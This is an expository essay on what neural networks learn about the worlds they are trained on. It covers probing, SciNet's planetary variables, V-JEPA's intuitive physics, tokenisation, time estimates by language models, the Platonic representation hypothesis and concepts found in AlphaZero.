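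Comparisons can also show that unrelated animals have arrived at similar abilities. The usual alternative explanation is shared ancestry, but Healy and colleagues found that ancestry had little effect on speed of vision once they had allowed for mass, metabolism and light. They compared only 34 species, so the evidence is modest, but it suggests that similar ways of life lead to similar speeds of vision. Animals with equally fast vision may still use it to track different things. Healy and colleagues suggest that small animals could signal to each other with flashes too fast for larger predators to see. Another species with equally fast vision might detect the flashes and ignore them.

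It is harder to find out how an animal interprets the signals it receives. Thirty visual ecologists who met in 2024 asked whether researchers could "step inside" another animal's perceptual experience, and *Emerging frontiers in visual ecology* (2025) presents this as a question for future work.

A story in von Baer's lecture illustrates the difficulty. A man in a forest hears a melody on a horn. A mite that was inside the horn says there was no melody, only an earthquake and a storm that threw it out. A spider on the outside says the horn vibrated, sometimes faster and sometimes slower. Both are right about what they felt. A biologist who measured the spider's sensitivity could establish that it could detect every note, but not whether it grouped the notes into a tune. To test that, the biologist could train the spider to respond to the tune, then play the tune in a different key and see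 whether the spider still responded.

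## Experiments that train machines on a world whose laws are known

Researchers who train a neural network on a world whose laws they know can record every number the network computes and check whether it tracks the true variables, whereas a biologist who trained the spider to respond to a tune would have to infer from its behaviour what it had tracked. The researchers can also train a second network that differs in only one respect, such as its input or its task, and see whether it tracks different variables.

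### Reading a variable off a network's activity

The standard method is probing. A probe is a simple formula that estimates a known variable from a network's internal activity, usually as a weighted sum:

estimate = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + c

Here a₁ to aₙ are the outputs of the network's units. Researchers find the weights and the constant c that fit best on some examples, then test them on others. They score the probe with R², which is 1 minus the probe's mean squared error divided by the variable's variance. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

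A high probe score shows that the network's activity contains the variable in readable form, but not that the network uses it. Suppose a network watches the object that steps round six cells, and has one unit per cell, which switches on when the object is there. Adding up the units for cells 1, 3 and 5 gives a perfect probe for whether the position is odd or even. Adding the units for cells 1 and 4 to twice the units for cells 2 and 5 gives a perfect probe for the position modulo 3. The network may use neither variable. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection to probing.

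A low score doesn't prove that the variable is missing either, because the network may store it in a form that no weighted sum can recover. A more elaborate probe might recover it, but might also be computing the variable itself rather than reading it from the network. To test whether a network uses a variable, researchers can alter the activity that encodes it and check whether the predictions change to match. They can also give the network a new task that the variable would make easy.

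### Planets seen from the Earth

Three well-known experiments of this kind date from before 2025, which makes them old for this fast-moving field. The oldest, *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2018), used networks that train in a few hours on a laptop. It introduced SciNet, a network that compresses its observations into a few numbers and must then answer questions using only those numbers. In one test, SciNet received 50 positions of a damped pendulum and could store three numbers. It stored the damping in one and the spring's stiffness in another, and left the third almost unused.

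In their best-known test, Iten and colleagues simulated 3,665 weekly observations of the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from the Earth. The observations were set in Copernicus's lifetime, with the Earth and Mars on circular orbits. SciNet could store only two numbers and had to predict the directions for up to 50 weeks. Its typical error was below 0.4 per cent of a full circle, or about 1.4 degrees. The two numbers were weighted sums of the angles of the Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun.

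The researchers limited which pairs of numbers SciNet could choose by allowing it to update each number only by adding a fixed amount every week. The table shows why this rule matters. It gives angles in degrees, starting when the Sun, the Earth and Mars are in line.

| Weeks | Earth, seen from the Sun | Mars, seen from the Sun | Mars, seen from the Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 27.6 | 14.7 | −7.5 |
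| 8 | 55.2 | 29.3 | −5.6 |
| 12 | 82.8 | 44.0 | 3.9 |
| 16 | 110.4 | 58.7 | 17.7 |

The angles seen from the Sun grow by the same amount in every interval, while Mars seen from the Earth goes backwards and then forwards at a changing speed. Under the fixed-step rule, a network that stored the Earth-based angle of Mars would soon have made bad predictions. The rule is therefore much of the reason the network stored the Sun-based angles. The input also contained one of those two angles in another form, because the direction of the Sun from the Earth is exactly opposite to the direction of the Earth from the Sun.

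The result is still interesting because SciNet had no instruction to use the Sun's point of view. It shows that preferring steady motion, as Copernicus did, leads to sun-centred variables. This preference doesn't single out the two angles that astronomers use, since their sum and difference also advance steadily. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) studied the same planets and again found weighted sums of the sun-centred angles.

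### One pendulum, several descriptions

SciNet received angles that someone had already measured. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, started from video, in which each frame contains 49,152 numbers. Their method has three steps:

1. A network compresses two consecutive frames and predicts the next two.
2. An algorithm estimates how many independent variables the compressed data contain.
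3. Another network compresses the data further, into exactly that many variables.

The algorithm counts how many data points lie within a certain distance of a given point. Doubling that distance multiplies the count by four if the data fill a flat sheet, and by sixteen if they fill a four-dimensional space.

| System | Variables in physics | Variables found |
|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2 |
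| Double pendulum | 4 | 4 |
| Double pendulum with an elastic arm | 6 | 6 |
| Lava lamp | Unknown | 8 |
| Fire | Unknown | 24 |

The estimate for the double pendulum was 4.7 before rounding, according to Columbia Engineering (2022). Chen and colleagues rounded it to 4, the nearest even number, because positions and velocities come in pairs. That is sensible, but it relies on physics that the researchers supplied. Rounding to the nearest whole number would have given 5.

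The variables were harder to recognise. Two of the double pendulum's four variables loosely matched the angles of its arms, but Chen and colleagues could not match the other two to any velocity, energy or combination they tried. A small network they trained as a probe could still estimate both angles from the four variables to within about 10 degrees. Its errors for the angular velocities were about 88 and 127 degrees per second, well below those of a probe given the same number of variables from a simpler compression method. The four variables therefore contained at least some of the familiar quantities, mixed together.

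Columbia Engineering reports that each time the researchers restarted the program, it found the same number of variables, but the variables were different. Hod Lipson, who led the laboratory, had wondered whether aliens would discover the same laws of physics. The university took the result to show that there are "alternative ways to describe the universe".

The restarts are weaker evidence for this than they seem. If two sets of variables each describe a pendulum completely, anyone can translate one set into the other, as with Putnam's two ways of counting objects.

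It also matters that each set of variables is complete. A pendulum's kinetic and potential energies are not a complete set, though Chen and colleagues suggest that they could replace its angle and angular velocity. A pendulum 20 degrees from the vertical has the same two energies whether it is swinging up or down at a given speed, but its kinetic energy is about to decrease if it is swinging up and increase if it is swinging down. An observer with only the two energies would need to remember an earlier reading to tell which will happen.

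*Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) added constraints that favour variables that change smoothly over time. For four systems, including a double pendulum, networks with the constraints produced variables that followed smooth paths. Networks without them produced highly disorganised variables for the same systems, so the difference came from the constraints.

### Forecasts inside a transformer

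An observer can see the positions of pendulums and planets, but in other worlds it has to infer the state from ambiguous signals. The best it can do then is assign a probability to each possible state. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) asked whether transformers trained to predict the next symbol in a sequence encode these probabilities.

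One of their examples is a source that repeats a pattern of three symbols: a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who joins at an unknown point has to work out where in the pattern the source is.

| Symbols seen | Chance that the next position is the fixed 0, the fixed 1 or the random bit | Chance that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 |
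| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 |

The forecast for the next symbol is the same after "1, 0" as after "0, 1", but the forecasts for the symbol after that differ. An observer who has seen "0, 1" knows that a random bit comes next and then a 0. One who has seen "1, 0" can't be sure of the symbol after next. A network that dropped this distinction because it makes no difference to the next symbol would predict worse one step later.

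For their main test, Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a source with three hidden states and three symbols. An ideal observer's probabilities for the three states always add up to 1, so each set of them is a point in a triangle, and the points the observer would reach form a fractal. A linear probe of the network's 64 internal numbers reproduced this fractal, even when the researchers fitted the probe on 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the points so that each was paired with the wrong input, the probe's output collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The probe had therefore not simply forced the data into the expected shape.

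Another source emitted two random bits and then a third that was 1 only if the first two differed. An ideal observer needs 36 different sets of probabilities to track it, many of which give the same forecast for the next symbol. Distances between the network's internal states matched distances between these sets with an R² of 0.95, but matched distances between next-symbol forecasts with an R² of only 0.31. The pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activity of all the layers.

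These results are good evidence that a trained network can come close to tracking what an ideal predictor would, which in the long run corresponds to the causal states. Shai and colleagues also cite work showing that recurrent networks, which have a different design, encode the same probabilities when trained on the same sources, and this gives some support to the convergence claim. However, the task allows other encodings, even if training tends to find this one. Someone has built a transformer by hand that predicts the third-bit source perfectly without encoding the probabilities in a form that a linear probe can read.

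Shai and colleagues didn't test whether their networks use the probabilities they encode. Their sources had only three to five hidden states. A board game or a language would need far more probabilities than a network has room for, so a network trained on either would have to compress them and lose some distinctions.

### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

Vafa and colleagues tested use by giving trained networks new tasks. They trained a transformer with 109 million adjustable numbers on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' next positions had an R² above 0.9999, even for systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law gives this force as

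F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that had learned to predict orbits by using Newton's law should need few examples. This one received the true force at 1 per cent of the points on orbits in our own solar system and predicted the rest poorly.

The researchers also trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and had a program search for formulas that fitted its predictions in five samples. The program found five different formulas, all nonsensical, and three of them didn't include the distance. When the researchers repeated the procedure with a model that had been given the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

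This comparison is partly unfair to the transformer. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but very little about that mass can be inferred from its positions, because the mass cancels out of the equation for the planet's orbit when the sun is much heavier. But this doesn't explain why the distance disappeared from most of the formulas. The formulas also mean little, because a search program will return some formula even for answers that follow no law.

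In a smaller test, an agent walks along a line of five positions, and a network predicts its next move from its earlier ones. The agent can't step left from position 1 or right from position 5. The trained networks always predicted a legal move, so they had to distinguish position 2, from which the agent can step left only once, from position 3, from which it can step left twice. But when Vafa and colleagues gave the positions new labels to learn, the networks tended to treat positions with the same legal next moves alike. The same happened with boards in the game of Othello. A distinction that a probe could find in a network may therefore have little effect on how the network generalises.

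In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found one cause of the failure with orbits in the input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network starts out treating neighbouring bins as unrelated words. A linear probe of the network's codes for these bins recovered the coordinates with an R² of about 0.86. Because the coordinates span 100 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, the typical error is about 11 times that distance, which is more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. A network without accurate distances can't apply a law that depends on them. However, the network might store positions in a form that a linear probe misses, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, and its accurate predictions suggest that it keeps them in some usable form.

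In small tests with a point that moves back and forth on a line, Liu and colleagues found that the probe's shortfall follows

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training symbols. Doubling the number of bins makes the shortfall about 2.5 times as large, and doubling the data makes it about 2.2 times smaller. Finer measurement can therefore leave a network with a worse map if its data don't grow as well.

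Networks that receive plain coordinates have no such map to learn, but their errors build up as they predict further ahead. Adding noise to the training data reduces this problem. Liu and colleagues then varied how far back the network could look. If the steps are short, a planet's next position depends only on its last two positions and its acceleration a:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

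Liu and colleagues found that a network that could look back over a long record fitted an ellipse and continued the curve, as Kepler had done. When they restricted the network to the immediate past, it represented forces instead, as Newton had done.

The planets followed the same orbits in both cases, so the difference in variables came from how much of the past the network could use. An observer of a single planet can translate between the force and ellipse descriptions, because the planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse. But the force description is more general, because if a heavy second planet joined the system, the forces would still add up, while the orbits would no longer be ellipses. However, Liu and colleagues knew which law they hoped to find and could choose their restrictions accordingly.

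### Predicting pixels or predicting a summary

It is harder to test whether a network has learned a concept as basic as that of an object. Psychologists show infants pairs of events, one possible and one impossible, and measure which the infants look at longer. In one impossible event, a ball rolls behind a screen and has vanished when the screen is removed. A network that has learned object permanence, the expectation that things still exist when out of view, should make a larger prediction error for this event than for the possible one.

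Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, used this method on Meta's video model V-JEPA. V-JEPA learns by predicting its own internal summary of hidden parts of a video, rather than their pixels. The summary can omit unpredictable details, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. On its own, this objective would reward a summary that never changes, the same problem Wolpert and colleagues raise with tests that check only whether a variable predicts itself. V-JEPA avoids this by predicting summaries produced by a slowly updated copy of the network.

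The largest V-JEPA model picked out the impossible video in 98 per cent of pairs on one benchmark, IntPhys, where guessing would give 50 per cent. A model trained to predict pixels did little better than untrained networks, as did two models from 2024 that answer questions about video in words. For object permanence alone, a smaller V-JEPA model gave these results:

| Benchmark | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
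|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| GRASP | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| InfLevel | 72.1% | 52.5% |

Garrido and colleagues conclude that their model succeeds mainly because it predicts a learned summary. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate that factor, because the pixel model also had different training data. The language models had to name the impossible video in words, which is a different test from measuring prediction errors. There is stronger evidence that the exact choice of what to hide matters little, since hiding random pixels instead of large blocks lowered the IntPhys score by only about five points.

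The smaller V-JEPA model was also no better than untrained networks at noticing when one object passed through another or when objects collided in an impossible way. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions may be too rare in the training videos, or that a network may have to handle objects to learn how they interact. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), an opinion paper, also argues that watching may not be enough. Poincaré similarly argued that we need to move to form the idea of space.

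### Size, data and design

Making a network larger changed what it learned less than changing its input or its task did. The same studies include several comparisons of this kind:

| What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Gave each bin in the one-dimensional test more than 8 numbers | Hardly any improvement in the map of positions |
| Reduced V-JEPA to 115 million adjustable numbers | Still above 85% on IntPhys |
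| Cut its training videos from 15 years of tutorials to 128 hours | Still above 70% on the properties tested |
| Trained it only on short clips of single movements | Close to guessing |
| Replaced the transformer with an older recurrent design in the test with five positions | Treated equal positions alike more often (0.78 against 0.48, where 1 is perfect) |

The kind of video mattered more than the amount. The single-movement clips show actions such as uncovering or throwing an object, while the tutorials show longer activities such as cooking. A network trained only on brief movements may not have to track objects that go out of view as much, but Garrido and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

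The result for the recurrent design resembles the one for planetary orbits. A recurrent network can't look back at earlier moves, so it has to carry the current position forward in its memory. The transformer that represented forces couldn't look far back either. These are only two cases, but they suggest that limiting what an observer can look up may lead it to represent the variables that physicists use.

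## What large trained models show about machine concepts

The researchers who trained SciNet knew the true angles of the planets and could look for them inside the network. Nobody has a list of the true variables behind the text and photographs that large AI models learn from, so researchers compare these models with people or with each other. Much of the evidence concerns language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text. Their input and timing are both unusual for an observer.

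### Words in pieces

A language model doesn't receive letters. A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into pieces, called tokens, and replaces each one with a number. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) gives the tokens that GPT-4 receives for "strawberry" when a punctuation mark comes directly before the word:

| Text | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
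| (strawberry | (str | aw | berry |
| .strawberry | .str | aw | berry |
| Number of r's | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Unlike an eye with one pigment, the tokeniser loses no information, since anyone with the list of tokens can rebuild the text exactly. But a model can't work out the letters in "berry" from the token's number alone. To count the r's, it must have learned from its training text that this token contains two. It must also have learned that "(str" and ".str" can begin the same word.

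Models learn a good deal of spelling this way. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), LLaMA3-8B spelled 94 per cent of single tokens correctly and Amber-6.7B spelled 59 per cent. Each model had its own set of tokens, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. All the models in the study named the first letter correctly at least 94 per cent of the time and did worse on later letters.

Counting letters is harder. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o often miscounted the r's in a test of 7,790 words, and in *CharBench* (2025) a group of models averaged only 50.3 per cent on questions about characters. Many models have since improved at counting the r's in "strawberry", but according to *Spelling Bee Embeddings*, recent models still got small variants of the question wrong in early 2026.

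The tokeniser is only part of the explanation. In *CharBench*, counting errors depended more on how often the letter occurred in the word than on how the tokeniser had split it, so some of the difficulty lies in counting. But models trained with extra information about the letters in each token got better at spelling and could count the r's in "strawberry". That experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the sensor, much as adding a pigment did in mice. *TokSuite* (2025) found that tokenisers that keep whole words together tend to make a model more vulnerable to typing errors, because a slip such as "doctro" replaces a familiar token with unfamiliar pieces.

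The basic units of text for a language model are tokens, and it has to infer the letters in them, whereas a child learning to read starts from letters and builds words out of them.

### A clock that counts tokens

A language model works in steps of one token. Between its reply and the user's next message it computes nothing, so a pause of ten seconds and one of ten days look the same to it unless the text includes a date. It has no clock while it writes, either. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, relate the two kinds of time by

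clock time = number of tokens × seconds per token

A model could in principle count tokens, but the seconds per token depend on the machine it runs on. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of a 200-token program that takes 4 seconds to generate on a fast data-centre chip, 8 seconds over the internet and 20 seconds on a home computer. Nothing in the text indicates which of these applies.

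Garikaparthi asked four models how many seconds each of 68 tasks would take them, and then timed them.

| Model | Typical estimate, as a multiple of the true time | Correlation between estimates and true times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 |

The two GPT models often predicted times that a person might need, such as minutes for a task that took the model seconds. The other two models' estimates were not reliably related to the true times. Estimates made after finishing a task were not much better. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8 seconds, and 30 seconds for longer tasks that had taken ten minutes.

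Garikaparthi also suspects that models judge a task's length by how difficult it sounds. In eleven pairs of tasks where the harder-sounding one finished first, GPT-5 correctly picked the slower task only twice. The idea is plausible but weakly supported, because the other three models scored close to half on the same pairs. If four models guessed at random, at least one would do as badly as GPT-5 about one time in eight.

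Wang and colleagues set an easier problem. Their models read two replies written at the same constant speed and had to pick the one that had taken longer to write. Six models were right between 67 and 92 per cent of the time, and nearly always right when they also received the token counts. So they can use length to compare writing times if they are told that the speed is constant.

In another version, timestamps showed that the shorter reply had taken longer. Given both the timestamps and the token counts, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen-2.5-72B were right in only 13 to 49 per cent of cases, worse than guessing. They often judged by length despite the timestamps. Two models trained to reason at length before answering, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and QwQ-32B, scored 94 and 99 per cent. Such models can reason correctly about clock time, as people born blind can about colour,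 but they need someone to supply the time, for instance an engineer who adds it to the text.

### Flowers, pasta and justice

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with people on about 4,400 words, such as "flower" and "justice". Large groups of people had already rated the words on 18 features. Seven features, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is, weren't tied to a particular sense or movement. Six concerned the senses, and five concerned parts of the body, such as how much people experience a thing through hand actions.

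People disagree about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues compared how well a model agreed with a person to how well two people agreed with each other. The table counts the features on which they found no evidence that the model agreed less well.

| Model | Trained on images | General features (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
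| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |

To find out whether images had helped, they measured how strongly each feature correlates with vision in the human ratings. Ease of imagining correlates strongly (0.69), and taste hardly at all (0.01). GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for the features that correlate strongly with vision, and the strength of this correlation accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in its improvement. For Gemini and PaLM the figure was 26 per cent.

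This suggests that images matter, but GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differ in many other ways, and OpenAI hasn't published the details. Xu and colleagues' own comparison with individual raters points to a more general improvement, because the feature on which GPT-4 closed most of the gap was taste, which pictures can't convey directly. More or better text could also have taught it which foods people find sweet.

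The task limits what the agreement can show. The instructions for excitement, for example, were to say how arousing "human beings" think each word is. A model could do this accurately and still organise its own concepts differently, just as a biologist can say which odours attract a tick without sensing the world as a tick does. Researchers have to look at a model's internal activity to find out how the model itself groups things.

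### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) examines the internal activity of vision models, trained on pictures, and language models, trained on text. It proposes that networks with different designs, data and training goals are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and text are two kinds of shadow, and a capable enough network could infer the real things from either.

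They measured the similarity between a vision model and a language model as follows:

1. Take 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, each with its caption.
2. For each picture, find the ten others that the vision model represents most similarly.
3. For its caption, find the ten others that the language model represents most similarly.
4. Count how many of the ten captions belong to the ten pictures, divide by ten, and average over the whole collection.

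Two models that always had the same neighbours would score 1, and two unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01. Huh and colleagues compared every pair of layers across the two networks and reported the highest score, because nobody knows which layers should match.

Language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families that predicted text better also matched vision models such as DINOv2 more closely. Among 78 vision models, the ones that could do more tasks were also more alike. Yet the highest score between a vision model and a language model was about 0.16, which means that, on average, the two models shared fewer than two in ten of an input's nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

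They argue that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, and that larger networks are more likely to find one that does. They also give a proof for an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to represent two things as similar when they occur together more often than chance would predict:

similarity(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ] + a constant

If sand and sea each appear in 10 per cent of scenes, they would appear together in 1 per cent by chance. If they appear together in 5 per cent, the ratio of the actual frequency to the chance frequency is 5. This ratio is the same in a collection of pictures as in a collection of captions, provided that each scene has exactly one picture and one caption and neither leaves anything out. A network trained on the pictures and a network trained on the captions then arrive at the same similarities between concepts.

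Huh and colleagues accept that two models can agree only about the information their data share, a limit that also applies to natural latents. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and some things that text can describe, such as a belief in free speech, can't be shown in a picture. In Huh and colleagues' test, more detailed captions raised the score for alignment between language and vision models.

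### Same neighbours, different distances

Larger networks can score higher on some measures of similarity even when they have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons. A network that uses more numbers to represent each item has more chances of an accidental match, and one with more layers offers more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match.

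Their remedy is to shuffle the captions, so that each picture has the wrong one, and repeat the whole comparison many times. This gives a threshold c that unrelated data rarely exceed, and the corrected score is

corrected score = (score − c) / (1 − c), or 0 if the score is below c

If shuffled captions rarely scored above 0.02, for instance, a raw score of 0.16 would become 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, a widely used measure that compares the overall pattern of similarities had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability. Afterwards the correlation fell to 0.45, and similarity no longer rose steadily with model size. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which things are close to each other, but not on how close they are.

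*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement extends beyond near neighbours. The team joined all the items in each model into a single network of links with the smallest possible total length, then checked which links two models shared. This overlap also rose with the models' ability. When the team required the shared links to match in length as well, the overlap fell and the trend flattened.

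Part of that fall comes from the strictness of the test. At the middle of its three settings, a link whose length differs by 10 per cent between the models counts for less than a ten-thousandth of a full match, so even small errors would remove most of the agreement. The result still matters for the theory because, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out, the idealised proof implies that the distances should match, and counting shared neighbours doesn't test this.

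### What happens with fifteen million pictures

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) raises the more serious problem that a collection of 1,024 pictures is very sparse. A vision model given a photograph of a car may match it to another car only because the collection contains nothing closer, and a language model given the caption may do the same. In a much larger collection, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make.

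Enlarging the collection from 1,024 pictures to 15 million lowered the score for DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the measure itself still worked on the larger collection. The score for vision and language held steady when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, to 1 per cent of the total. The two kinds of model therefore group items into similar broad categories but order the items within them differently.

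The captions do not seem to fully explain the limited agreement between vision and language models. Koepke and colleagues had Gemini write descriptions of up to 500 words for another set of photographs, but agreement stopped improving at between 100 and 250 words, well below the agreement between two vision models. They borrow Uexküll's term and describe the two kinds of model as having distinct but overlapping Umwelten.

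They also report that, among recent language models, higher scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer go with a closer match to vision models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, reply that the captions caused this. They compared 21 language models with the vision model DINOv3 and calculated how strongly the match correlated with the language models' scores on a test of general knowledge.

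| Captions | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Short and machine-written | 0.26 |
| Short and noisy, from Wikipedia | 0.46 |
| Long and detailed, written by people | 0.66 |
| The same, cut to a tenth of their length | 0.59 |

Clean captions seem to reveal more agreement. But the 21 models include old ones such as BLOOMZ, so the correlation could be high even if the newest models had stopped improving. Herbst and colleagues also used only 1,024 pictures at a time, so their results concern broad categories, where Koepke and colleagues already accept that the models agree. On the better captions, a vision model and a language model shared just over three in ten neighbours, while two models of the same kind shared about five in ten.

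Size may matter less than the training task. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports that a text network with 109 million adjustable numbers matched vision models' representations more closely than language models 660 times as large did. The smaller network belongs to the same family as V-JEPA and doesn't learn by predicting the next token. The paper also presents a theorem that networks trained separately on pictures and text will learn the same representation, apart from a rotation, if both kinds of data depict one world and the training pairs relate the same states of that world. The result depends heavily on the training pairs, because whoever chooses them decides which differences the networks should ignore. Whoever lists the states in Richens and colleagues' theorem makes the same kind of decision.

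### Agreement that people put into the data

Suppose someone watches the object that steps round six cells, using a sensor that registers only odd or even, and makes a picture and a caption of each reading. A vision network trained on the pictures and a language network trained on the captions would agree perfectly, but neither would learn the position modulo 3. Their agreement would largely reflect the person's sensor, so it would provide very little evidence about what another observer of the ring would track.

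The same objection applies to the tests of the Platonic hypothesis. People took the photographs, usually of things they thought worth photographing, and wrote most of the text. Meta trained DINOv2 without labels, but chose the training images partly for their resemblance to images in research collections such as ImageNet, which people had sorted into categories. Koepke and colleagues say that broad agreement is to be expected when models train on overlapping internet data. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to build systems that think like people, which could make the systems alike even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

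Cameras are another human influence on what models learn. Huh and colleagues report that the colours that occur together in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, give roughly the same map of which colours are similar as two text-only models, RoBERTa and SimCSE. The map also resembles the one that psychologists derive from human judgements. All three results depend on human vision, because digital cameras record red, green and blue to suit the three kinds of cone in human eyes, and the text and judgements came from people with those eyes. A camera designed for a bee's vision would have to record ultraviolet.

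The confound doesn't show that the agreement is false, but it makes any difference between networks and people more informative than a match.

### Patterns in pictures that people can't see

Andrew Ilyas and his colleagues at MIT found one such difference in 2019. They started from the fact that a change too faint for a person to notice can make an image network mistake a dog for a cat. They made many such changes and labelled each picture with the network's mistaken answer. To a person, the labels were plainly wrong, with dogs labelled "cat", for example.

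They then trained a new network on this collection and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels, where it did far better than guessing. Only the faint patterns in its training pictures could have helped it, so those patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs of cats. The first network had been using real regularities that people don't see.

Networks of different designs often make the same mistakes on such altered pictures, which suggests that they pick up some of the same patterns. The machines converged on variables that people lack, even though people had chosen the photographs and the categories. However, the patterns may be features of the photographs rather than of cats. Fine texture that survives in a small digital image might not help an animal that has to recognize cats from every angle and in every light.

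### Chess without human games

AlphaZero comes closer to learning without human data, because it played only against itself. In 2025, Lisa Schut, Been Kim and their colleagues published a method for finding concepts in AlphaZero that human players lack. They looked for patterns in the network's activity that separated the line of play it chose from lines it rejected. They kept the patterns that were typical of AlphaZero's games but not of human games, and that another network could learn from examples.

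Four grandmasters then tried to solve chess positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions of the same kind. All four did better on the new positions. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, and four players make a small sample. The method also favours concepts that people can learn, since it discards any that the second network couldn't learn. The result is still good evidence that a system trained without human games can find useful ideas that human players had missed or neglected, and that experts can begin to learn them from examples.

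AlphaZero also found much that people already knew. In an earlier study, DeepMind researchers used probes to detect many familiar chess concepts in the network's activity, such as the balance of pieces between the two sides. AlphaZero had learned these concepts without studying human games. A player who gives away a queen for nothing usually loses, so any learner can discover the value of the pieces.

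This is better evidence for convergence than the match between vision and language models, because AlphaZero had only the rules and the aim of winning in common with human players. But its programmers gave it the board as a grid of squares, with the type and position of every piece already marked. The experiment can therefore show which concepts a learner builds from pieces and squares, but not whether a learner that received only raw signals from the board would have divided it into pieces at all.
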